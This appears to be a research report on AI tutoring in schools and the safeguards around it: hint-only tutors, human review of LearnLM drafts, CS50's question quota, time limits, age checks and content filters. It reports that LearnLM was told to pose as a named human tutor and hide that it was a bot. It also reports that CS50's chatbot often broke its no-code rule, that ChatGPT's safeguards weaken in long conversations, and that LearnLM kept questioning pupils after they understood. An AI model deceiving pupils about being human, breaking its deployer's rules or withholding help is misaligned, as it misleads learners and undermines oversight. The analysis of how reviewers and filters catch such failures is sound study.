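GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but pupils can still copy their answers and may be more tempted to. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on 11 fraction problems, then solved three more without it. They did worse on those three than people who had worked alone throughout, and gave up more readily. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern among students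 learning to write proofs. Their homework scores rose with earlier access to AI, but their scores on the next exam did not clearly change.

However, unrestricted chatbots don't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they had to write without it.

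The task probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish trial. A pupil can copy the answer to a maths problem and move on. The undergraduates had the same limited time whether or not they used AI, and many spent it reading. A hint-only rule is therefore better suited to exercises than to reading about a new subject, where it could stop the chatbot from giving a useful explanation.

### Newer trials of restricted tutors

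Education researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 ahead of about four others.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest trial of a hint-only tutor. Pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Over two years, pupils assigned to the programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than pupils in ordinary remedial lessons, many of whom also used practice software. Based on other research, about the same gain would be expected from Khan Academy without AI.

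Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in just 17 percent of the practice sessions where they got something wrong. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Most pupils received few hints, so the trial is weak evidence about how well hints teach. It is better evidence about what happens when a school gives pupils a tutor that responds only when asked. Khan Academy made the chat open by default in January 2026, but this did not detectably increase use.

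In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. In one group, a tutor opened a conversation after every attempt, and nobody checked its messages. It used questions to guide people who had made a mistake towards the correct equation, which resolved 64 percent of their errors. If somebody still hadn't found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave it.

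The tutored group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on harder versions of the practised problems than people who had read an explanation of the correct answer. This result only just reached statistical significance, and the group did no better on questions that went beyond what they had practised. The tutoring also took 13 minutes, compared with about 7 for the explanations. In the extra time, the other groups could have worked through nearly three more problems, which might have helped them just as much. But the tutored group found the session less frustrating despite its length, which matters if pupils would otherwise ignore the tutor.

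The results for children were less certain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, some of whom were offered AI help. The help improved their next attempt after a mistake. A week later, the gains were only marginally significant and appeared mainly where pupils also had to get several answers right in a row before moving on.

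The largest benefit comes from a trial that let instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who ran the Turkish trial with others. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.59. Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. But they also built simulations, role-plays and practice tests, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. One professor repeatedly rewrote a chatbot's instructions, but it still gave away details, so a hint-only rule can fail if it exists only in the prompt.

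### A teacher behind each message

Eedi, a British company, runs a maths platform on which each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question corresponds to a known misconception. For example, one question asks for the value of 2*r*² − 4*r* when *r* is −2. The correct answer is 16, and a pupil who answered 0 had probably taken −4 × −2 to be −8. Eedi could pass that diagnosis to a tutor.

The AI model in the trial was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with further training for teaching. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception. It was instructed to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* lists further restrictions: the tutor starts only after a wrong answer, deals only with the misconception behind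 it, doesn't accept screenshots of homework, and stops once the pupil has understood or is making no progress.

LearnLM only drafted the messages. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one and had to be willing to send the final version as their own. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The team randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. Each time one of the 74 needed help, the platform chose at random between a tutor working alone and a tutor supervising LearnLM. Because the same pupils had both kinds of session, the comparison is fairer with so few participants, but the trial can't show what months with only one kind of tutor would do.

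| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Answered any later question on that topic correctly | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

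Each range in brackets has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate, according to the team's statistical model. Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than a hint at helping students correct mistakes, and their results differed little from each other.

On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a tutor alone, with a range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The team puts the probability that LearnLM's sessions were better at 93.6 percent. Pupils answered the new question on the same day, so this is a much easier test of lasting knowledge than the exam in Turkey.

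In a company press release, Eedi's chief executive called the trial "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely provide tutoring of this quality. The paper calls it exploratory, which is a much better description. The trial also never tested LearnLM without a teacher.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4 percent of them unchanged, or 76.4 percent counting those with edits of only one or two characters. The press release gives 82.3 percent for what seems to be the same measure, but the paper's numbers add up to 76.4.

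Of the 926 edits, 44.3 percent adjusted the pace of the conversation, 33.6 percent made a message clearer or corrected its context, and 19.5 percent changed its tone, often by removing emojis. Most of the edits to pace let a pupil stop. In one case, the pupil had found the right answer and LearnLM drafted a request for the pupil to explain why it was right. The tutor replaced the request with a one-line explanation. All five tutors the team interviewed mentioned pupils' frustration with LearnLM's continual questions.

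The tutors spent much of their effort correcting over-blocking. They loosened the hint-only rule when the chatbot withheld an explanation from a pupil who no longer needed to struggle for it. Asher and colleagues' tutor used a limit of six replies as a crude automatic version of this judgement, but the limit applied equally to bored pupils and those close to the answer.

The tutors may also have cut short some questions that would have helped pupils. Eedi's Bibi Groot, who helped lead the trial, suspects that LearnLM's pupils did better on the next topic because it made them examine their own reasoning, while experienced teachers tended to diagnose the problem and fix it quickly. In Google's g-AMIE study, doctors' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved. It is unknown whether the tutors' edits also did more harm than good, because no comparison group received all of LearnLM's drafts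 unreviewed.

### What a 76 percent approval rate shows

As with Caddy, the approval rate depends on both the drafts and the people who check them. Let *e* be the share of drafts that need a change, *d* the share of those that tutors notice and change, and *f* the share of good drafts that they change anyway. The share they approve is then

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

The numbers below are invented, but in each row tutors approve 744 of 1,000 drafts unchanged, as they did in the trial.

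| | Drafts that need a change | Of these, changed | Good drafts changed anyway | Flawed drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tutors | 256 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| Fussy tutors | 100 | 90 | 166 | 10 |
| Rushed tutors | 400 | 240 | 16 | 160 |

A high approval rate can therefore reflect a good model, tutors with too little time, or both. Like other reviewers, tutors can become less vigilant after reading many good drafts in a row.

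The LearnLM Team report five factual errors, or 0.1 percent of all drafts, but this is a minimum. The tutors who looked for errors after the trial reviewed only the 926 drafts that somebody had changed. Any error that a tutor had missed and approved would be among the other 2,691, which nobody checked.

The five errors were mostly small. For example, LearnLM misstated a pupil's answer and once put a Chinese word into an English sentence. In another draft, its question to a pupil gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Because this edit changed only one character, the draft counts among the 76.4 percent that tutors approved with "zero or minimal edits". Nearly all the other tiny edits only removed or changed an emoji, but this one corrected a maths error.

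The review found no harmful or risky content, but this finding too covers only the edited drafts, and the conversations were short exchanges about maths with a teacher present. Even if all 3,617 drafts had been clean, the true rate of harmful drafts could still be as high as about one in 1,200, by the calculation used for Utah's prescription renewals. Eedi's newsletter overstates the evidence by referring to "over 3,000 conversations", when the trial had that many messages and far fewer conversations.

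The pupils' results are better evidence that LearnLM was reliable. They did at least as well in its sessions as with a teacher alone, which would be surprising if the tutors had been approving large numbers of bad messages. Half of the edits changed 59 characters or more, which also shows that the tutors were paying some attention. The approval rate was probably high mainly because LearnLM wrote good short hints when it was given the answer and the misconception. But average results can't reveal a rare serious error or how many minor flaws the tutors let through.

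To find out, Eedi could have other teachers read a random sample of the 2,691 approved messages, mixed with edited ones, without knowing which were which. It could also check whether individual tutors approved a larger share of drafts when they had more pupils. A rise would suggest they were short of time, because the quality of the drafts shouldn't depend on how busy the tutor is.

The rate is also less impressive for a whole conversation than for a single message. A typical session had about eight drafts. If each had a 74.4 percent chance of approval without changes, independently of the others, only about 9 percent of sessions would need no edits. The true share is probably higher because edits tend to cluster, but many pupils would have received at least one message that a teacher wanted to change. Since a teacher corrected about a quarter of what the AI wrote, *Research Notes*, from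 the education research group Stanford SCALE, goes too far in taking the approval rate and the pupils' results as signs that AI can be reliable "on its own".

### The cost of checking every hint

Tutors in the trial switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching alone, so the team couldn't measure how much time approval saved. The team later ran a small simulation in which six tutors played pupils and six others took on new conversations until they couldn't handle any more.

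| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions per hour | 35 | 41 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

With LearnLM, a tutor could talk to about 50 percent more pupils at once. But each session took longer, so the tutor completed only 16 percent more sessions an hour, and the cost per session fell by 14 percent. The cost estimate assumes a wage of £35.29 an hour and a constant supply of pupils who need help. In a real classroom, a school would also have to pay tutors while they waited for a pupil to make a mistake.

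A tutor handling 41 sessions an hour, with eight drafts a session, has about 11 seconds per draft to read the pupil's message and LearnLM's reply, decide whether the reply is suitable, and rewrite it if not, as happens with about one draft in four. This is feasible for messages of a line or two, but it leaves little time to consider whether a different question would have been better. Tutors were probably less busy in the trial, so its approval rate may not hold at the workload that produces the saving.

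Staff time made up nearly all the cost, as with Alaska's probate chatbot, and LearnLM added only about a third of a penny per session. If a tutor had to supervise only one session in ten, the average cost per session would fall from 86 pence to about 9 pence, which gives a company a financial reason to stop checking everything.

Full supervision is still cheap compared with ordinary tutoring. Pupils in the tutoring group had about 13 sessions each in seven weeks, which would cost roughly £11 per pupil at the simulated rate. At that pace, a 39-week school year would cost about £60 per pupil. Khanmigo costs about $15 a year, and intensive human tutoring in the United States often costs several thousand dollars. A school might reasonably consider £60 good value for tutoring that pupils actually use, although waiting time would raise the price.

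### Supervision in Eedi's later trials

Eedi started a second trial with Google DeepMind in April 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involves 1,525 pupils in ten British schools. Tutors still review every message from the AI and can edit or reject it.

The larger change is in the information given to the AI. One group of pupils has an AI tutor that gets only the current question and misconception, as in the first trial, while another group's AI tutor also gets the pupil's past results and difficulties. The remaining pupils get either a human tutor alone or Eedi's standard videos and practice. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised maths test. Tutors change groups from day to day, not within a lesson, which should make it easier to measure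 how many pupils they can supervise.

The trial may still miss a modest benefit. Its planners calculated that, with 1,200 pupils, it had only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December.

Because a tutor approves the messages in both AI groups, the results won't show what approval contributes. Approval may add little to average learning. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains for people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, even though its AI tutors had fairly simple instructions. But those students had chosen to prepare for a difficult exam, and a bored 13-year-old may depend much more on a teacher who notices when to stop.

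Groot has described Eedi's eventual plan as a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". The AI would talk to pupils without a tutor reviewing its messages first, and software would alert a tutor to take over when a conversation went wrong. The software would have to detect the problems that tutors now correct, most commonly a pupil losing patience. An impatient pupil may give short answers or guess, which looks much like ordinary confusion.

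Another Eedi trial, which runs from September 2026 to June 2027 in 28 schools, already seems to use lighter supervision. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes an AI tutor that opens a conversation after a wrong answer and a human tutor who joins when a pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving messages. Starting the conversation automatically avoids Khanmigo's main problem, but the human safeguard still depends on pupils asking for help, which few did in Tennessee.

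Less supervision would also require more honesty about who is writing. Pupils in the first trial knew that their tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same in both kinds of session. LearnLM's instructions were to pose as a named tutor and not reveal that it was a bot. One of its model replies reminded rude pupils that they were speaking to "a real person". That was partly true while a teacher approved every message, but it would be false if no teacher had read the conversation.

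## Question quotas and time limits

Even if a chatbot gives only hints, students can keep asking for more until they have nothing left to work out. Harvard's CS50 course also limited how often students could ask its chatbot, the CS50 Duck, for help. Some companies limit how long people may chat, mostly out of concern for teenagers and people in distress.

### Ten hearts

*Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes a quota in which each student starts with ten "hearts", spends one on each question and regains one every three minutes. That allows at most 30 questions in the first hour (the first ten plus 20 regained) and 20 in each hour after that. At the reported cost of $0.05 per prompt, a student costs the course at most $1.50 in the first hour and $1 in each later hour.

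Students regain a third of a heart every minute, so a student who asks *r* questions a minute runs out of hearts after 10/(*r* − 1/3) minutes.

| Pace | Hearts run out after | Questions asked by then |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions a minute | 6 minutes | 12 |
| One question a minute | 15 minutes | 15 |
| One question every two minutes | 1 hour | 30 |
| One question every three minutes | Never | No limit |

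The quota therefore affects only students who ask questions in quick succession, for example by pasting in each error message without trying to understand it. Once they have used about ten hearts, they have to wait up to three minutes before each further question.

Most students asked far less than the quota allowed. In November 2023 the chatbot cost about $1.90 per student per month, which implies about 38 prompts a month, only eight more than a student could send in the first hour. The quota protects the budget mainly by limiting the worst case. A program that used every heart for 24 hours could send only 490 prompts, which would cost $24.50.

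Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the quota. The course pays for every request to the model, and they want to give students time to think. They hope that limiting the number of questions will lead students to word them carefully, and that an enforced pause will help students return to a hard problem with a fresh eye.

These reasons could justify quite different quotas. If cost were the only concern, CS50 could allow more questions whenever prices fell. Alaska's probate chatbot cost about half a cent per question in one setup, a price at which a student's first 30 questions would cost about 17 cents. But lower prices don't reduce the time a student needs to think, so as prices fall, the case for the quota depends more on its benefit to learning.

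That benefit is unproven. In an end-of-term survey, 86 percent of respondents said they loved or liked CS50's AI tools, but this doesn't show whether the quota helped them learn. To find out, CS50 would have to compare students with different quotas. It could randomly assign quotas of 5, 10 or 20 hearts among its tens of thousands of online learners, then compare their results on a test without AI. Some students asked CS50 to loosen the quota because they wanted to chat without restrictions. The course refused to abolish it but said it would keep adjusting it as costs and usage changed.

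### The chatbot since 2024

*Improving AI in CS50*, the 2025 follow-up paper by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, does not mention hearts. It reports that about 211,000 students had sent the chatbot 10 million queries by mid-November 2024, at an average cost of $1.50 per student per year. Most of the drop from $1.90 a month seems to come from lighter use. The average student had sent only about 47 queries in 17 months, presumably because many online learners tried the chatbot a few times and left. The cost per query works out at roughly 3 to 4.5 cents, depending on how CS50 calculated the average, so it had not fallen very far.

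The main concern in the paper is that the chatbot often broke its rule against writing code for students. About 22 percent of its replies contained blocks of code, and the share rose from 20 to 25 percent when CS50 switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. A block of code doesn't necessarily give away a solution, but at that rate a student would get about two such replies for every ten hearts used, so the quota would only slightly delay someone trying to get solutions from the chatbot.

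The chatbot had 317,000 users by the time of a 2025 workshop for teachers, according to CS50 (2025). CS50's *Syllabus* for autumn 2026 still allows students to use it. Neither the syllabus nor the course's online description of the chatbot mentions a quota, so CS50 may have changed or dropped the hearts.

The syllabus also bars students from using ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools for anything except the final project. A quota depends heavily on a rule like this. A student who obeys it has to think, wait or ask a person after running out of hearts, but one who ignores it can open another chatbot and get a complete solution, which is worse for learning than an eleventh hint.

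### Small trials of rationed help

Two small experiments have tested rationing more directly, though both combined it with other restrictions. *AI literacy over tool design* (Azimi, 2026) randomly assigned 33 master's students in a data analysis course either to an AI coach or to any AI tools they liked. The coach gave hints but no code, limited students to 25 hints and 15 minutes per session, and required them to write a short reflection at the end. After seven weeks, both groups had similar scores on assignments and a test of concepts, although students with the coach felt more confident.

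Few students seem to have rationed their hints well. Some used most of them on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones, while others finished with most of theirs unused. A few looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted tools. The students who did best in both groups had made their own rules, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it. CS50's hearts are less prone to this problem because they refill, so a student who wastes ten early has ten more half an hour later.

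Students who had used the coach told Azimi that, when working with unrestricted tools at home, they caught themselves asking whether a question was "worth a hint". CS50 hoped to encourage this habit, but the evidence comes from a handful of interviews.

In the other experiment, reported in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), 24 students wrote a short essay with no chatbot, with an unlimited one, or with one that accepted three prompts and gave brief, general guidance. Essay quality was similar in all three groups. Five of the eight students with limited access would have handed in the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, two or three different answers would have erased that gap. The limited group also used more of its prompts for major revisions,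 while the unlimited group asked for more small corrections. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a moderate effect on learning in either direction.

A quota on questions also treats all questions alike. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) examined 18 students and found that those who asked more questions had lower exam marks. But the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for programming experience, probably because beginners asked more and scored lower. The kind of question mattered more. Students whose questions mostly sought a finished answer had much lower marks, while there was no such pattern for questions that sought understanding. A quota that took two hearts for "fix this for me" and none for "why does this happen?" would discourage the kind of question linked to lower marks, though students would soon learn to phrase the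 first as the second.

A ten-question allowance would make no difference to most conversations. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 54 percent of conversations with an AI tutor in a semester-long cybersecurity course contained three questions or fewer. Another tutor, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), made students wait ten seconds after every five questions. The wait was meant to share access fairly, and it is too short for much reflection. Similarly, OpenAI brought back five-hour usage windows for some ChatGPT tools in August 2026 to manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority.

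### Why long conversations are riskier

Time limits have a different justification. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

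Part of the explanation may be that a model rereads the conversation before each reply. CS50's standing instructions, for example, were close to 1,000 tokens long. After 200 messages of 150 tokens each, they would make up only about 3 percent of the text the model reads. The rest would be the user's words and the model's own earlier replies, which it tends to continue in the same way. Grow Therapy saw something similar when its coach gradually adopted clients' views of their disputes. But OpenAI was describing behaviour that comes from training as well as instructions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

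Longer conversations are also riskier because they contain more replies, even if the safeguards never weaken. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation of 20 replies has a 2 percent chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation of 400 replies has a 33 percent chance. Splitting the 400 replies into 20 conversations would leave the total risk at 33 percent. A limit on conversation length therefore helps only if the error rate rises as conversations grow, or if the limit makes people chat less overall.

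A break may not help if the accumulated text is what weakens the safeguards, because that text is still there when the user returns to the same conversation. Starting a new conversation would remove the text, but it could also remove the message in which the user first mentioned suicide.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported progress in its own tests. Its latest models behaved as intended more than 95 percent of the time in long conversations it chose because they were likely to go wrong. That is reassuring for ordinary use, since most conversations are much easier. But the models may still fail in up to one in 20 difficult cases, where failure matters most.

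### Reminders to take a break

ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025. Each is worded as a question, and users can dismiss it with a click and carry on. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people stop when they see one, and there is little other public evidence on whether such reminders work.

Azimi's interviews give a reason to doubt that reminders work, since reminders mainly provide awareness. Students with unrestricted tools were uneasy about how much they relied on them, but said they could not stop because the tools were too efficient to give up. Awareness alone did not change how students worked, but a rule did. However, these were master's students doing programming exercises, and a reminder may help somebody who has lost track of time at 2 a.m. more than somebody who already knows they have a problem.

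California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours of continuing use that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. This rule applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so a city's housing chatbot would probably be exempt. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts in users of any age. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

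Three hours is a long time to wait before a compulsory reminder. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening may never see one, despite spending 75 hours a month with the chatbot. Counting total use over a day or week would catch this pattern and be harder to evade by closing the app for a few minutes. The rule also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, so a company that avoids finding out may have fewer duties than one that checks.

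Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Because the rule covers users of all ages, chatbot operators do not need to check anyone's age to comply. The notice does not have to suggest taking a break.

Many more rules may follow. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the technology policy think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of laws would burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and opposes age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas borrowed from social media. The warning about a patchwork is fair, but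 parental controls don't protect a teenager whose parents don't know about the account.

### Character.AI's limit and ban

On 29 October 2025, the American company Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for under-18s by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and lower the limit over the following weeks. The company's users chat with invented characters, many created by other users. Several families had already sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their teenagers' suicides.

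This would have been a large change for many people. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users at the time, and just under 10 percent of them said they were under 18 (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). That is up to 2 million teenagers, not counting any who had lied about their age.

The two-hour limit was already stricter in practice than California's rule, since nobody who obeyed it could reach a three-hour reminder. But two hours a day is 14 hours a week, enough for a strong attachment to form. The company seems to have decided that no amount of open-ended chat was clearly safe for teenagers. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the ban responded to specific safety concerns. He cited unanswered questions about long-term effects and OpenAI's admission about long conversations.

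EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors who lost chatbot access could still generate images and read their old chats, and that the company promised tools for making videos and stories with its characters. This is a form of scope restriction, which is sensible if the harm comes from private conversations with the characters and not from the characters themselves.

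The ban's effect on teenagers' wellbeing is unknown, and its effect on the company is hard to isolate. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on 12 October that it had filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it would wind down the service, which was still running, if nobody made a suitable offer. Losing its youngest users presumably hurt the company, but CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also points to the families' lawsuits, which the company would have faced even without the ban.

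### How companies check age

A limit for minors works only as well as the method used to identify them. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can easily invent one. Character.AI added software that estimates a user's age from behaviour, including the type of character they choose to talk to. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company planned to combine its own model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. If those left a user's age in doubt, the company might ask for a face scan or government identity document, according to TechBriefly (2025).

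Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about whether the age checks would work. Even good age-estimation software makes many mistakes when it checks millions of users. Suppose 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and the software correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly flag 900,000 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. Those adults would have to prove their age or lose access.

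OpenAI faces the same problem with ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The service has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chat, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that OpenAI tries to enrol all young users automatically. Mistaking an adult for a teenager does less harm here than under a ban, because the adult can still use the chatbot. A company that offers a restricted version can therefore flag people more readily than one that shuts them out.

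Age checks also reduce users' privacy. A company has to analyse conversations to estimate age from them, and a face scan or identity document adds another sensitive record. Such records can be sold in a bankruptcy. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a personal blog, Brinsa writes that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. The offer depends on the histories being transferred without asking users again.

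### When the chat stops

People who reach a limit can turn to other sources, which may be less safe. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 of 132 students (15 percent) reported using another chatbot even though they had a working tutor. The share was highest, at 23 percent, among those whose tutor had access to the problem but answered with guiding questions, although the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. None of these students had run out of questions, so a strict quota might well drive more away.

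A teenager who loses a favourite character can switch to other services, including general chatbots and smaller companion apps with weaker safeguards. Character.AI can show that minors spend less time on its own service, but not whether they spend less time with chatbots overall. Researchers would have to track individual teenagers across services to find out.

Time limits can also harm people who are in distress when the time runs out. A timer runs regardless of what the user has just written, so it can cut off a conversation about suicide at the same point as one about homework. Continuing may be dangerous if the safeguards have weakened, but ending the conversation abruptly may be too, especially for someone who has told nobody else about their distress.

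A deployer can reduce this risk by checking for signs of crisis before it enforces the limit, and by handing the person over to somebody who can help, as Grow's coach does when it alerts a client's therapist. Character.AI had no therapists to alert, but its shrinking allowance gave teenagers nearly four weeks to get used to the change or tell somebody about it. A deployer that sets a daily limit can similarly warn users 15 minutes before the end, while they still have time to ask where else they can get help.

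## Content filters and alerts in school chatbots

Unlike a time limit, a content filter checks the content of every message. In a school chatbot, it can also alert an adult when a pupil seems to be in trouble. South Australia's EdChat, New South Wales's NSWEduChat and Khan Academy's Khanmigo all work this way. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles chose instead to stop most or all of their pupils from using generative AI at school.

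### What each chatbot blocks and whom it alerts

South Australia's Department for Education built EdChat with Microsoft, using the same model as ChatGPT. Its filter blocks inappropriate or harmful material, and the department keeps pupils' messages on its own servers. According to the department's *EdChat* page, the chatbot is for teaching and learning, not for wellbeing support. When a message triggers the filter, the school may receive a notification through its existing internet filtering system. The notification goes to the principal by default, but the principal can delegate the task to someone such as a wellbeing leader.

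The department doesn't monitor EdChat in real time, but secondary pupils can use it at any hour. If a message triggers an alert outside school hours, the school may not learn of the alert until the next school day. The delay could last until Monday for a message sent on Friday night, and for weeks for one sent at the start of the summer holidays unless the department makes other arrangements.

The appendix to the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat* (2024) describes an evaluation of EdChat's first year, which covered 9,766 pupils and 1,414 educators at 16 schools. The department's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025) adds that 41 percent of pupils and 36 percent of educators had used EdChat at least once. A language model sorted about 90,500 pupil conversations by school subject, and 94 percent fitted a subject.

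That figure is weak evidence that pupils kept their personal problems out of EdChat. The health and physical education category included mental health, drugs and sexual health, so a pupil asking about their own depression could count as studying the curriculum. This category had 5,948 conversations, slightly more than the 5,788 that fitted no subject. The evaluators accepted some inaccuracy in the sorting and called the statistics indicative only. They studied how much pupils used EdChat and for what, but did not study how often its filter made mistakes.

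New South Wales tested its chatbot in 16 schools in early 2024 and then in 50, according to the NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat* page. The state opened it to all public school pupils from Year 5 (about age ten) in October 2025. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* gives the date as the 14th. The department reports time savings for teachers and high engagement, but no error rates for the chatbot's content filter.

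The NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* describes a profanity filter, an analysis of meaning that looks for harmful content, and restrictions on topics. The chatbot is for schoolwork only, and the department wants pupils to take anything else to a trusted adult. The chatbot records every question and answer. The department's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* states that teachers may review conversations and that the filter may alert the school to concerns about self-harm. If staff then judge that a child is at significant risk, the department may have to report the case to the state's Department of Communities and Justice.

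Khanmigo, the hint-only tutor from the Tennessee trial, flags a broader range of content. Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* lists profanity, threats made as jokes, sexual or other mature content, references to self-harm, and bullying. Its rule of thumb is that pupils should write only what they could say aloud in a classroom with young children present. This is a strict standard for a 17-year-old writing about a war novel. An undated version of the rules, Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo*, also excludes non-educational use, including asking Khanmigo to do one's classwork.

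Khanmigo keeps a chat history in which parents can see flagged conversations. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains that a flagged conversation triggers an alert to the parent if the child got access through a parent. For a school account, the alert goes to the teacher who set the assignment, or to the main teachers of all the pupil's classes on the system if the pupil wasn't working on an assignment. Administrators receive only alerts above a certain severity, and only if the district has chosen this option.

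A pupil with six teachers could therefore set off six alerts with one message, and each teacher might assume that another was dealing with it. Alerts to teachers also have the same format whether the pupil swore or mentioned suicide, so a teacher has to open each one to find out how urgent it is.

### Severity levels and thresholds

Microsoft's standard filter is probably the best public guide to how the two Australian chatbots sort messages. NSWEduChat is hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and Microsoft says EdChat uses built-in safety features to block inappropriate questions and harmful replies. But neither department appears to have published its settings, and both may have added their own checks.

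The filter's classification models rate each message as safe, low, medium or high in four harm categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each category, the deployer sets one threshold for questions and another for answers. The software blocks any message rated at or above the threshold, but never one rated safe in every category. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives "medium" as the default for all thresholds, so messages rated low get through.

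The threshold names are easy to misread because "low" is the strictest setting. Microsoft describes it as the least restrictive on one of its pages, so a school that followed that page could get the opposite of what it wanted.

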